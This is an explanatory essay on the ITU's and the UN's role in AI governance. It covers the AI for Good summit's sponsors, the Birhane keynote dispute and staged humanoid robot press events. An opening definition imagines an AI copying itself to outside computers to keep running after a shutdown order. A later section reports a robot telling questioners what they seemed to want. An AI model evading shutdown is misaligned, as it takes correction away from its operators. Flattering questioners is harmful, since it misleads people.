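# The International Telecommunication Union and UN Summits in Public Discussion of AI Risk and Capability

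## What the ITU and the UN can do about AI

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations' specialised agency for digital technologies. Twenty European states founded it in Paris in 1865 to make their telegraph lines work together. Today it has 194 Member States and about 900 non-voting members, including companies and universities. Since 2017 it has run AI for Good, a programme and summit on uses of artificial intelligence. Since then, the UN General Assembly has created a panel of scientists and a forum for governments on AI, the Security Council has invited company heads to speak about it, and in November 2026 Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. These bodies mostly bring people together to discuss what AI can do and what might go wrong, and governments occasionally agree on a text.

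Four terms come up often in these discussions. A *capability* is something an AI system can do, as shown by tests or use, such as imitating a person's voice from a short recording. A *risk* is a possible harm, weighed by its likelihood and severity. Voice imitation carries a risk of fraud, since a criminal can use it to call a woman in her son's voice and ask for money. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one when it came out in March 2023, but it no longer is. *Loss of control* means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. This would happen if an AI program copied itself to outside computers and kept running after its operators ordered it to shut down, and they could not reach the copies. A program that misbehaves until someone switches it off has malfunctioned, but its operators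 still have control.

### An agency for networks

The ITU works through three sectors. The radiocommunication sector manages the radio spectrum and satellite orbits so that one country's signals do not interfere with another's. The standardization sector writes technical standards for networks, and the development sector helps poorer countries build and use those networks.

AI is now part of all of this work. In March 2026 the agency's Secretary-General reported on it to the ITU Council, the 48 Member States that govern the agency between its big conferences. According to the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), radio engineers are studying AI for monitoring the spectrum, and one standards group is working on security threats from AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and on ways to identify such agents. The agency also runs a course in which officials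 draft five-year AI governance plans. The same document gives a total of over 470 AI standards and related publications, but this includes texts still in preparation, and much of the work concerns matters like predicting call quality or compressing images.

The ITU's legal powers are strongest over radio, where its Radio Regulations are a treaty that binds the states party to it, but even there it depends on governments to act. Iran complained to the ITU about Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, which was reaching users in Iran without the government's permission. The ITU ruled in Iran's favour in October 2023 and again in March 2024, but it could not turn the service off.

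The ITU's technical standards are recommendations, which a company has to follow only if a law or a customer's contract requires it. The ITU has no treaty on AI, and it cannot license a model, inspect a laboratory, demand test results or fine anybody. Where such powers exist, they belong to national governments and, in Europe, to the EU and its members under the AI Act.

### Which meetings can decide anything

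"The UN discussed AI" can mean that diplomats spent weeks negotiating the wording of a text, or only that a guest gave a speech.

| Meeting | Who convenes it | Who may speak | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Good summit | The ITU, with other UN bodies as partners | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups on the programme | Talks, demonstrations and reports |
| ITU Plenipotentiary Conference | The ITU, every four years | Member States; observers have little speaking time and no vote | Resolutions that direct the ITU's own work; changes to its founding treaties |
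| General Assembly | The UN, in yearly sessions | All 193 UN Member States, and some observers | Resolutions, which only recommend action to governments but can create and fund UN bodies |
| Security Council | The member holding that month's presidency | Its 15 members, and the states and experts they invite | Decisions that bind every Member State; statements; often just a record of what people said |
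| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The UN, under a General Assembly resolution | Governments and stakeholders (the UN's word for participants other than governments) | A summary by the two co-chairs |
| Special summit, such as Bridgetown | A host government with the UN | Those whom the hosts invite | A call or summary by the organisers, or a text that governments choose to endorse |

Only the Security Council can bind governments that disagree, and for AI this power is largely theoretical. A binding decision needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, where most developers of frontier models are based. In practice, the Council has used its meetings on AI to hear speakers, whose statements go on the record but bind no one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke there on 23 September 2026, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global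 digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026).

A formal text doesn't necessarily change this. At an ITU policy forum in Nassau two months before the 2026 Plenipotentiary, delegates adopted five "Opinions" on subjects such as the digital divide and space connectivity. These were non-binding and were meant to bring governments closer together before the Plenipotentiary, which does take decisions (IT-Online, 2026).

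### How the UN took up AI

For several years after 2017, the ITU's summit was mostly about applications of AI, such as health, farming and disaster warning. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the question of who should govern the technology by appointing a High-level Advisory Body on AI, made up of 39 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took part in none of seven prominent AI agreements and initiatives outside the UN.

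That finding is the main argument for involving the UN, since it is the one place where all those countries already have a seat. But the experts made modest proposals. They asked for an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a fund and training network for poorer countries, a framework for data, and a small office in the UN Secretariat. They considered an international AI agency with its own powers but did not recommend creating one yet.

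Governments took up the first two proposals within days. On 22 September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to creating the panel and the dialogue. They settled the terms almost a year later, in August 2025, when General Assembly resolution 79/325 established the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military uses of AI. A standards exchange now exists too. The ITU and three other standards organisations keep a shared database of over 800 standards and technical publications.

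The Scientific Panel first met, online, on 3 March 2026. The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, back to back with the AI for Good summit. The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference ran in Doha, Qatar, from 9 to 27 November, and the Bridgetown summit took place on 23 November, during the conference's last week.

The ITU, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, together form the secretariat of both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The ITU's authority on AI therefore comes from both the General Assembly, which brought it into AI governance, and its own members, whose instructions are considerably narrower.

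### Who sets the ITU's mandate

Those instructions come from the Plenipotentiary Conference. *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) describes the procedure. It was published by the Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet and attends as an observer. Every four years the Member States adopt a strategic plan and a budget, elect the leadership, and revise the resolutions that guide the staff. Proposals come from single governments or, more often, from regional groups that have agreed on a common position. Companies and civil society groups cannot vote, but they can join some of the smaller working meetings and lobby delegates in the corridors.

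Member States have expanded the ITU's remit at these conferences before. It originally covered international telecommunications, and since 1998 they have added information technology in general and a growing amount of work on the internet. In Bucharest in 2022, they adopted the first Plenipotentiary resolution on AI, Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). Member States told the ITU to act on AI "within its mandate and core competencies" by continuing its work on AI related to telecommunications and fostering the kind of networks that AI needs. The telecommunications work consists mainly of studies, shared information and training that help networks run more efficiently. Member States also instructed ITU staff to continue AI for Good with other UN agencies to realise the benefits of AI for development.

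The resolution doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". The closest phrase is "opportunities and challenges". It also doesn't mention regulation, ethics or frontier models. Speakers who warn about loss of control at an ITU summit are using a platform that governments approved for another purpose. The resolution doesn't forbid such warnings, but it doesn't ask the ITU to act on them.

### What Doha agreed

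CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 Member States sent delegations to Doha and that 158 signed the Final Acts, the collected decisions of the conference. In Bucharest, 157 had signed, according to IT-Online. Member States also re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, as the ITU's Secretary-General, with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*).

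*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists three published priorities for AI: promoting the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", supporting international AI standards and best practices that make communications more efficient and resilient, and helping developing countries build skills. "Interoperable" means that systems from different makers can work together.

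Much of this was already in the 2022 resolution, including efficiency and skills for developing countries. Security and interoperability are new as stated aims, as is the explicit backing for AI standards, which in 2022 came up only in a passage on the work of other organisations. The ITU was already writing AI standards, so governments seem to have caught up with its staff on this point. Arete News described the outcome as an agreement to expand the ITU's work on AI. That may be right, but the published list doesn't settle it, because the list is a press summary and the 2022 text is a full resolution. "Secure" in an ITU document is also likely to mean protection against intrusion and misuse of networks, so reading it as a mandate on the dangers of frontier models would be a stretch.

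### The quarrel over the remit

Before the conference, governments had put forward six proposals for changing Resolution 214. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant, describes them in *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID opinion piece in favor of keeping the resolution. He considers five of them modest. These came from the African, Arab and European regional groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Viet Nam together. But by his account, the sixth, from the United States, would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. He also points out that the United States and Canada had jointly submitted one of the proposals from which the resolution grew in 2022.

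The change of name would be odd if taken literally, because "superintelligence" usually means AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, and a resolution on that subject would hardly cover traffic management in a mobile network. The proposed ban is easier to understand. Other bodies already work on AI principles and standards, and Resolution 214 lists some of them, including UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so an agency of telecommunications experts has no obvious claim to add ethics to its duties.

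Others who wanted the ITU to keep to its field did not go nearly as far. The Internet Society accepted ITU studies on AI as long as they stayed within its technical remit and did not duplicate work elsewhere. EU governments, in the Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), backed the agency's AI role "within its mandate" and mentioned the AI for Good summits with approval. In the same document they called for zero nominal growth in the unit on which Member States' contributions are based. The ITU's staff had asked for more money for AI that spring, so holding the budget down could limit the work as effectively as any wording about the mandate.

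The arguments for and against a larger ITU role in AI are almost the same as those in an older dispute about the internet. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* treats the central issue as how far the agency's responsibilities should extend when companies, engineers and non-profit bodies already do so much to coordinate the internet. Governments fought over this in Dubai in 2012, when they revised the treaty on international telecommunications. Only 89 of the 152 countries present signed, and the United States, Japan, India and the United Kingdom were among those that refused. Some states still want a larger ITU role, and they have a reasonable case. A small country with no large technology company and few engineers to send to standards meetings has little influence in the bodies that run the internet today, but in the ITU it has the same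 vote as the United States. Opponents answer that this also gives governments that censor the internet a say in how it works.

The outcome of the American proposal in Doha is not public. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November but restricted them to authorised users. CircleID noted that the ITU's closing announcement does not explain how delegates resolved the disputes over its role in the internet. The published priorities still refer to "AI", so delegates probably did not adopt the new name. The priorities also contain nothing on governance, regulation or ethics, but neither did the 2022 resolution. If delegates did adopt a ban in some form, the ITU would be in an awkward position, because the General Assembly has given it a role in running a dialogue with "AI Governance" in its name.

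## How the AI for Good summit is organised, funded and programmed

AI for Good is the part of the ITU's AI work that outsiders are most likely to know. The first summit took place in Geneva from 7 to 9 June 2017. It grew out of a collaboration with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that offers cash prizes for solving hard technical problems and was then running an AI competition. ITU's *Steering Committee* lists three people who steered the early summits: Amir Banifatemi, who led the AI prize at XPRIZE; Reinhard Scholl, the deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau; and Stephen Ibaraki, an entrepreneur who chaired an investment firm.

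The summit has continued to hold competitions. The second summit, in 2018, produced 35 proposals for AI projects, and the 2026 programme had contests for startups, film-makers and teams of young robot builders. The event went online in 2020 because of the pandemic and returned to Geneva in July 2023. In its closing statement that year, the ITU (2023) described the purpose as finding practical applications of AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on issues such as hunger and health. It added that participants had discussed guardrails. The ITU calls the edition of 7 to 10 July 2026 the seventh, so it evidently doesn't count the online years.

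The ITU organises the summit and the Swiss government co-convenes it. Another 53 UN bodies are partners, according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2025), the letter that invited governments and members to the 2026 edition. Some run their own sessions. In 2025, for instance, the UN's training institute gave a briefing on AI policy.

The published attendance figures don't show whether the summit itself is growing, because they count different things each year. For 2024, NE Herald's *Global AI summit in Geneva fights misinformation and deepfakes* gives 25,000 people from 145 countries. That almost certainly includes people watching online, since an ITU list of passes, probably for the 2023 edition, mentions an auditorium with 2,200 seats. The ITU (2025) reported over 11,000 participants from 169 countries for 2025, but that figure also covers an event of the World Summit on the Information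 Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) gives over 12,000 from 177 countries for 2026, a figure that covers a week of UN meetings on digital subjects.

General entry used to be free. By 2025 there were also passes at 890 and 4,900 Swiss francs (CHF), according to Sustainable Finance Daily's *AI For Good Global Summit 2025*. For 2026 the ITU announced a participation fee. *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, a page on Geneva's tourism website, lists a basic Discovery Pass at CHF 25 for students and CHF 50 for other visitors, a Gold Pass at CHF 890 and a Leaders Pass at CHF 4,900. The Gold Pass gives access to the Centre Stage, where the keynotes take place, and the Leaders Pass adds a gala dinner and private networking, according to ImpactAlpha. Delegations of Member States, UN agencies, civil society groups and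 people under 18 pay nothing. The prices therefore don't keep out organised critics of the industry, though they might deter an independent researcher without such an affiliation.

### Who pays for it

Tickets are only one source of money. ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026) itemises the cash that the agency received on top of its regular budget. The lines for the 2025 summit, including a workshop, a lunch and South Korea's "golden sponsorship", add up to about CHF 2.8 million. That is more than half of all the sponsorship money that the ITU took that year. These were the ten largest payers:

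| Payer | Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| Swiss foreign ministry | 260,000 |
| DLA Piper, a law firm | 250,000 |
| China Mobile (two payments) | 221,000 |
| China Telecom | 187,500 |
| Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in the United Arab Emirates | 187,500 |
| Microsoft | 180,000 |
| DeepGreenX, an American company | 150,000 |
| China Unicom | 136,000 |
| Deloitte, a consulting firm | 130,000 |
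| South Korea's science ministry | 112,500 |

Chinese companies and institutes gave roughly CHF 865,000 towards the summit and American companies roughly CHF 790,000, excluding Lenovo, which could be counted as either Chinese or American. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is listed as a contributor. Google paid nothing towards the summit, but it gave the ITU CHF 786,136 for a skills programme, more than any company gave for the summit.

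The invitation letter offers sponsors the chance to host a workshop or networking lunch, or to put together a pavilion of startups. China Mobile paid CHF 60,000 for a sponsored workshop, and Huawei's Swiss subsidiary paid CHF 45,000 for a lunch on AI standards.

Large sponsors also get access to UN officials. The ITU's programme for 8 July 2025 includes an invitation-only "UN Leaders Roundtable Lunch", which it describes as a gathering of senior United Nations officials. The guest list includes the heads or deputies of several UN agencies, along with people from Microsoft, Deloitte, DLA Piper and the Technology Innovation Institute. The ITU doesn't state in the programme that the seats came with sponsorship, and some of these firms work with the UN anyway. Still, a rights group would have had trouble getting an hour with the same officials.

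### What is on the programme

The invitation letter reserves a slot for heads of state and government and offers senior officials places on panels. It does not explain how the ITU picks anyone else.

ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026) describes the summit as a platform for "showcasing and helping scale up AI applications". The talks on standards and policy also cover harder subjects, such as the security of AI agents, model testing and deepfakes. The 2026 programme had more than 300 sessions on five stages.

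The first day of the main programme in 2025 gives some idea of the mix. The ITU's programme describes 35 sessions that began before 14:00 on 8 July. Sorted by the main subject of each description, they divide as follows:

- 18 were courses, contests or hands-on workshops, many of them for children and students.
- Five were art, music or exhibits.
- Five dealt with uses of AI, or with the maps, networks and computers that such uses need.
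- Four dealt mainly with harms and risks.
- Three fit none of these groups, among them the UN lunch and a conversation with the musician will.i.am.

Someone else might put two or three sessions in different groups. None of the 35 was about standards or government policy, but the programme lists "AI Governance Dialogue" and "International AI Standards" as featured themes of the summit, so those topics are missing only from this part of the week.

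By this count, risk took up about a ninth of the sessions. But on the main stage that morning, two critics of the industry had 50 of the 160 minutes that people could also follow online. One was Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who spoke about the hidden cost of AI agents. The other was Abeba Birhane.

### The Birhane keynote

Birhane leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and had served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The ITU had advertised her to the press alongside the heads of Salesforce and Sony AI. Her talk was titled "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". Technosolutionism is the habit of treating social problems as technical ones.

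Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), a rough transcript that lacks the opening minutes, records Birhane's argument. She began with products that fall short of their advertising, such as "autonomous" software that turned out to depend on engineers in India. She then said that algorithms used to assess welfare claimants in India, Japan and the Netherlands had mostly hurt people who were already badly off. Amsterdam tried to do better with a system that scored applicants on 15 criteria and ignored names, ages, nationalities and area codes. The city also asked outsiders to criticise the design, but it still had to halt the project.

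She then turned to the data. When researchers gave language models the same sentence in standard American English and in another dialect, the models rated the standard English speaker as brilliant and the dialect speaker as lazy and stupid. Filters that clean up training data removed the language of racial minorities and of gay and transgender people more often than that of others. She compared using such systems on complex historical and political problems to "building with rotting wood and expecting a palace".

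Amsterdam is her best example because the city followed the usual advice and still failed. But it is only one project, and it concerns decisions about people. A system that predicts floods from satellite images may also fail, but probably not for the same reason, and a good part of the summit is about problems like flooding.

Birhane discussed the companies only towards the end. She said that Microsoft and Google advertise their good works while holding contracts with governments that commit war crimes, and that they had fired employees who objected. She asked the UN to end its partnerships with such companies. She also wanted cloud computing regulated as a "dual-use" technology, one with both civilian and military uses.

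Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, writes that she sent the organisers an abstract more than a month before the summit and her slides a week before, but they did not raise objections until about two hours before she was due on stage. In an interview with Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, she said they first praised her work so much that she knew something was wrong. They then gave her the choice of changing the slides or turning the keynote into a fireside chat without any. She had declined invitations to fireside chats in earlier years and had accepted this time because it was a keynote.

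They went through the slides one by one. Birhane took out every mention of Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and removed a slide that accused Meta of illegally downloading data. The remaining dispute was over a slide with the words "No AI for War Crimes" and the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers wanted her to remove it or add hundreds of other logos so that it did not single out those five companies. When she refused, they told her to withdraw, but they changed their minds about ten minutes later. Birhane suspects this was partly because another speaker had casually suggested calling *The New York Times*. She gave the talk with the slide included.

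Afterwards Birhane published both the original and altered slides. The altered set, *AI for social good* (2025), still has about thirty slides and makes the whole academic case, including studies of biased data, welfare systems, badly paid data labellers and energy use. One slide still describes companies that "enable war crimes" as unreliable stewards of social good. The text does not mention Gaza, Israel or Meta, which fits her account of what the organisers cut. On stage, she restored some of the removed names by criticising Microsoft and Google aloud. The official video is missing the first five or six minutes, and she wrote that nobody had told her why.

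The ITU told Coda Story that speakers were "welcome to share their personal viewpoints about the role of technology in society", and did not deny that it had asked for the cuts. Birhane said at the time that nobody from the ITU had contacted her or apologised. She later gave the uncut version at MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's festival, according to the podcast episode *Abeba Birhane*.

Birhane concluded that the ITU was protecting big technology companies and its sponsors. The payments give this some support. Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Cisco, three of the five companies on the disputed slide, had paid a total of CHF 315,000 for that summit. But Palantir and Meta do not appear among the ITU's payers, and most of the cuts were about a war, not a company. Because the ITU's members are governments, it has its own reasons to be nervous about the word "genocide" on its main stage,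 and it might have asked for the same changes if no company had paid. My best guess is that both motives played a part.

### Does the summit promote AI?

In *AI for Good* (2026), an interview for the AI Now Institute, Birhane argues that the phrase "AI for good" gives companies an answer to every criticism, because they can always point to some good work. She thinks hunger and violence against women need political decisions, which software cannot supply. She would drop the term and support small local projects that don't use it. *No AI for Atrocity Crimes; No Safe Space for Complicit Tech Companies*, an undated open letter from the week before one of the summits, asks the UN to stop legitimising the industry.

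Speakers seem to get onto the summit's main stage because they are well known, and sponsors' money seems to buy workshops and lunches, despite the charge that companies buy the stage. Birhane counted 82 speakers on the Centre Stage in 2025 and found 37 from industry, five from universities and three from civil society. She did not break down the other 37, who were presumably officials, journalists and artists. Industry was clearly the largest group, but this doesn't mean that its speakers had paid. The ITU (2026) announced 48 featured speakers for the following summit and listed 16 of them under technology and industry. Only four of those 16 came from sponsors: Microsoft, Amazon, Deloitte and the Technology Innovation Institute. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom were all in the top tier of sponsors but had nobody among the 48. Salesforce's chief executive spoke in both years, but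 the company is on neither year's list of sponsors.

The criticism of the name is stronger. A summit called AI for Good invites people to show good uses of AI, and its governing resolution requires the ITU to run it for that purpose. Microsoft has a research group called the AI for Good Lab, whose head appears three times in the programme for the first two days of the 2025 event. Birhane says that such summits spend very little time on whether there is sound evidence for the promised benefits. The ITU's announcements do little to answer her, because they give the number of participants, countries and demonstrations but seldom report what became of a project a few years later.

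The ITU argues in its defence that an open platform has to include everybody. "All voices need to be at the AI table," Bogdan-Martin said in Electronic Specifier's *United Nations AI meet gives everyone a voice*. This is a good reason to invite companies, since they build the systems and know things about them that no government does, but a weaker reason to take their money. Still, somebody has to pay for the summit, and governments that want to hold down the ITU's budget have little standing to complain about sponsors.

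The ITU also deserves credit for inviting Birhane, a known critic, giving her a keynote and in the end letting her speak. She told the audience that this was "a good start". The organisers evidently accept the view that AI does harm, but they have more trouble with a speaker who names the company or country responsible.

### The Global Commission

In July 2026 the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, a standing body for company heads and political leaders. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of the American software company Salesforce. They serve an initial term, while Bogdan-Martin is permanent vice-chair, according to Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'*.

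The Commission started with 44 members. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) names Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, along with the president of Estonia and policymakers from countries such as Namibia, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission*, from Compare the Cloud, also names the president of Iceland and the chief executives of Vodafone, FedEx and the Indian conglomerate Reliance.

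The AI for Good Global Commission has a broad task, which its *Strategic Overview* describes as finding "practical pathways" to trust and responsible innovation. The overview lists questions about the limits of large language models, the concentration of computing power and data, and whether young people who rely on generative AI will learn less and have poorer judgment. It does not list loss of control. Commissioners meet once a year at the summit and issue "calls to action", which are short statements of priorities with projects attached.

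At the first meeting, on 8 July, they called for urgent action on trust, access and real-world uses, goals that few people would oppose. According to paulkagame.rw, Kagame said that the aim was more than conversation and that agreements should lead to "tangible and practical outcomes". In allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), he said success depended on cooperation between the public and private sectors. Axios doubted that such a mixed group could agree on concrete goals, given how far apart governments are on regulation, and thought it might do best at bringing AI to the 2.2 billion people without internet access. That seems right, because the ITU has worked on internet access for decades, and a phone company and a minister can make a deal about it without settling what "responsible AI" means.

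The *Strategic Overview* says that the ITU provides the new Commission's secretariat, but not who pays for it. The new Commission is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU runs with UNESCO and which receives money from companies. In 2025 Huawei gave CHF 44,007 for the Broadband Commission, and the satellite company Viasat gave CHF 7,990. These sums are small, and the new Commission may be funded differently.

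The main objection came during the week of the launch, in the *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), published by ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law. Its more than 45 signatories include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and many digital rights groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America. They welcomed the Commission but objected to the "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation". They pointed out that the ITU had helped for twenty years to defend the principle that governments and companies should not settle digital policy between themselves. They asked for independent members from civil society and universities, and a regular way to contribute to the Commission's work.

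An apparently earlier version of the Commission's web page, *About the Commission*, said that the body brought together leaders from "government, business, civil society, and international institutions". The later version omits civil society and adds that new commissioners will join and broaden the range of views. The edit made the description more accurate. It is not yet known whether the new members will include the letter's signatories or anyone like them.

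The Commission cannot bind anybody, but its members include people who run large AI companies and countries, and they can act on what they agree without a UN vote. The signatories also asked how the Commission relates to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, where civil society does take part. The *Strategic Overview* says only that the Commission will "complement" them.

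## How robots and demonstrations present AI capability to the public

Many of the newspaper and television pictures of AI for Good come from its exhibition hall, where robots dominate. In 2025, 100 of the 150 exhibitors were there for robotics, according to ITU's *AI for Good 2025* (2025).

An exhibition gives a different picture of AI from a test. In a test, someone other than the maker usually chooses the tasks, every system gets the same ones, and failures count. At an exhibition, the exhibitor chooses the task, brings the table and the objects, and rehearses. A robot that folds only one shirt in five correctly would do badly in a test, but a genuine film of one success could still mislead a laundry into buying it.

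The closest thing to a test in 2025 was a competition for 10- to 18-year-olds. The organisers required the teams' robots to find blocks representing disaster victims, sort them by urgency and take them to a hospital without human control.

### The robot press conference of 2023

On 7 July 2023 the ITU put nine humanoid robots on a podium in Geneva with some of their makers, and invited reporters to question them. The moderator said the aim was to show the capabilities "and perhaps the limitations" of robotics, according to UNifeed's *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (2023), a video package from the UN's service for broadcasters.

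Six of the nine robots answer questions in the transcript in Slashdot's *Nine AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Hold Press Conference at UN Summit*:

- Sophia, from Hanson Robotics
- Grace, a healthcare robot in a nurse's uniform
- Desdemona, a "rock star" with purple hair
- Ameca, from the British company Engineered Arts
- Ai-Da, which makes art
- Nadine, a likeness of the Geneva professor Nadia Magnenat Thalmann

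Another robot on the podium, Geminoid HI-2, works by remote control. Timoshenko made this clear beforehand in *Exploring the potential of humanoid robots for social good*, a post on the summit's website.

In advance publicity, ITU (2023) called Grace "the world's most advanced humanoid healthcare robot", and Timoshenko wrote that it could prepare meals and clean. Nobody at the press conference asked Grace to do either. The reporters, whom the organisers had asked to speak slowly and clearly, could judge only how well the robots talked.

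In the most famous exchange, a reporter asked whether robots might be better at governing, "especially considering the numerous disastrous decisions made by our human leaders". Sophia replied that robots could "lead with a greater level of efficiency and effectiveness than human leaders" because they lacked human biases and emotions. David Hanson, its maker, objected that all its data came from people and included their biases. He suggested that humans and AI might make the best decisions together. Sophia then agreed with him but also claimed that AI could provide "unbiased data", contradicting what he had just said about its data.

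The journalist John Breeden, who watched online, blamed the reporter's wording. In Nextgov's *What AI-powered robots have to say about their future with humanity* (2023), he argues that chatbots tend to give the answer the questioner seems to want. The exchange fits this explanation well, because Sophia went along with two leading questions that pointed in opposite directions.

The robots gave conflicting answers about jobs. Grace said it would "not be replacing any existing jobs". Nadine first seemed to mistake the question for one about singing, then said AI could create new jobs "while also replacing some existing ones". The robots also disagreed about regulation, with Ai-Da in favour and Desdemona against any "limitations".

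A reporter from Qatar needed four attempts to ask Ameca whether it would rebel against its creator, because the robot kept interrupting. Ameca eventually replied that its creator had "been nothing but kind to me". Earlier, it had misinterpreted a question about when robots would "hit the mainstream" as a question about hitting people, and had promised not to hit anyone. It then stopped mid-sentence and slowly lowered its arm. Sophia had also stopped partway through an answer about poverty.

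### Who wrote the answers

It isn't clear how much of what the robots said had been written in advance by people. The organisers did not specify, according to KSAT's *UN tech agency rolls out human-looking robots for questions* (2023), a later version of the Associated Press (AP) story. It also cites Hanson Robotics' website, which says that Sophia sometimes uses lines from a team of writers. Reuters' *Robots say they won’t steal jobs, rebel against humans* reports that many of the robots had recently received generative AI and that their answers surprised even their inventors. Three of Desdemona's four answers in the transcript include a plan to turn the world into a playground, so somebody had presumably given it a character to play, either in a script or in instructions to a language model.

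Will Jackson, who runs Engineered Arts, disclosed the most, but only after a clip seemed to show his company's robot, Ameca, rolling its eyes at a question about rebellion. He told Taylor (2023), in *No, A.I. robot did not side-eye a question about killing people*, that Ameca used OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about two seconds to produce an answer. His company had programmed the robot to look up and to the left during the wait so that people would not think it had frozen. The apparent eye-roll therefore served the same purpose as an hourglass on a computer screen. The organisers had told reporters that any delays would come from the internet connection and not from the robots, but for Ameca that was at best half the explanation.

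Jackson also said that language models have no emotions or intentions, but that people can easily imagine they do when a robot appears to listen and then speaks. His company makes this even easier by advertising that Ameca can "strike an instant rapport with anybody".

The news agencies mostly turned single answers into the opinion of a group. *Robots take questions at Geneva press conference* (2023), an early version of AP's story, added in its headline that the robots "say they could be better leaders than humans". AFP's story ran as *AI robots at UN reckon they could run the world better* (Millard, 2023), although no robot had spoken of running the world. Reuters' headline about jobs fits Grace's answer but not Nadine's. AP's later version was a clear improvement because its headline and first sentence are about a UN agency that presented some robots, and it includes the caveat about scripts.

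Hanson's objection also disappeared from some of the coverage. AFP ran Sophia's two answers together as if nobody had spoken in between. The three-minute UNifeed package that the UN offered to broadcasters also left out the objection, and its shot list includes none of the breakdowns, so it omitted the limitations the moderator had promised to show. The ITU published the full recording of about 40 minutes, so anyone could check the coverage against it.

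### Sophia at the UN in 2017

Sophia had appeared at the UN five years before ChatGPT came out, at a meeting on technology and development in New York on 11 October 2017. The official programme, published by the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC, 2017), lists the robot and Hanson as panellists. It also includes a "brief dialogue" between Sophia and the UN's Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed.

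Mohammed asked Sophia how the UN could help people who had no internet or electricity. According to IISD (2017), a research institute that reports on UN meetings, Sophia began its answer by saying that the future is already here, a line usually credited to the novelist William Gibson. Report.az's *Robot Sophia joins discussions at UN headquarters* (2017) quotes Sophia as also telling the audience, "I understand meaning of the words". In an interview with Hanson, published as Scoop's *A Robot’s 'Father' Discusses Progress in AI* (2017), the UN's own news service similarly said that Sophia "can understand speech".

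A program can turn speech into text and choose a suitable reply without understanding what the words refer to. Several AI researchers thought Sophia's makers were hiding this difference between replying and understanding. In January 2018 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, compared the robot to a conjuring trick and suggested the name "Potemkin AI". The robot's Twitter account replied that it was "a bit hurt". LeCun was responding to a news site's interview with Sophia, not to the UN event, but his criticism applies to both.

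Ben Goertzel, who presented Grace and Desdemona in 2023, was Hanson Robotics' chief scientist in November 2017, when he told *The Verge* that Sophia did not have human-level intelligence but that it did not trouble him much if people thought it did. He expected AI to reach that level within five to ten years, so he thought believing it already had was a smaller mistake than believing it never would.

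Goertzel was right to expect fast progress, but this is a weak defence of the show, because a delegate judging whether a machine can advise a ministry this year needs to know what it can do now. The UN also made the problem worse than a talk show would have by giving the robot a panellist's seat and repeating its maker's description as news.

### Do humanoid robots change what people believe?

In 2022, Serena Marchesi and colleagues at the Italian Institute of Technology reported three experiments in which a total of 119 people interacted with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. In two of them, the robot greeted each participant, asked their name and kept eye contact. It then watched short documentaries with them and reacted with sounds and expressions of sadness, awe or happiness. In the third, it made no eye contact, talked only about its own calibration and responded to the films with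 beeps.

The researchers asked participants, before and after they met the robot, whether its actions in a set of pictures came from intentions or from its programming. People who met the sociable version became more likely to choose intentions, while those who met the mechanical version did not. In both cases, the researchers had programmed the robot or controlled it remotely.

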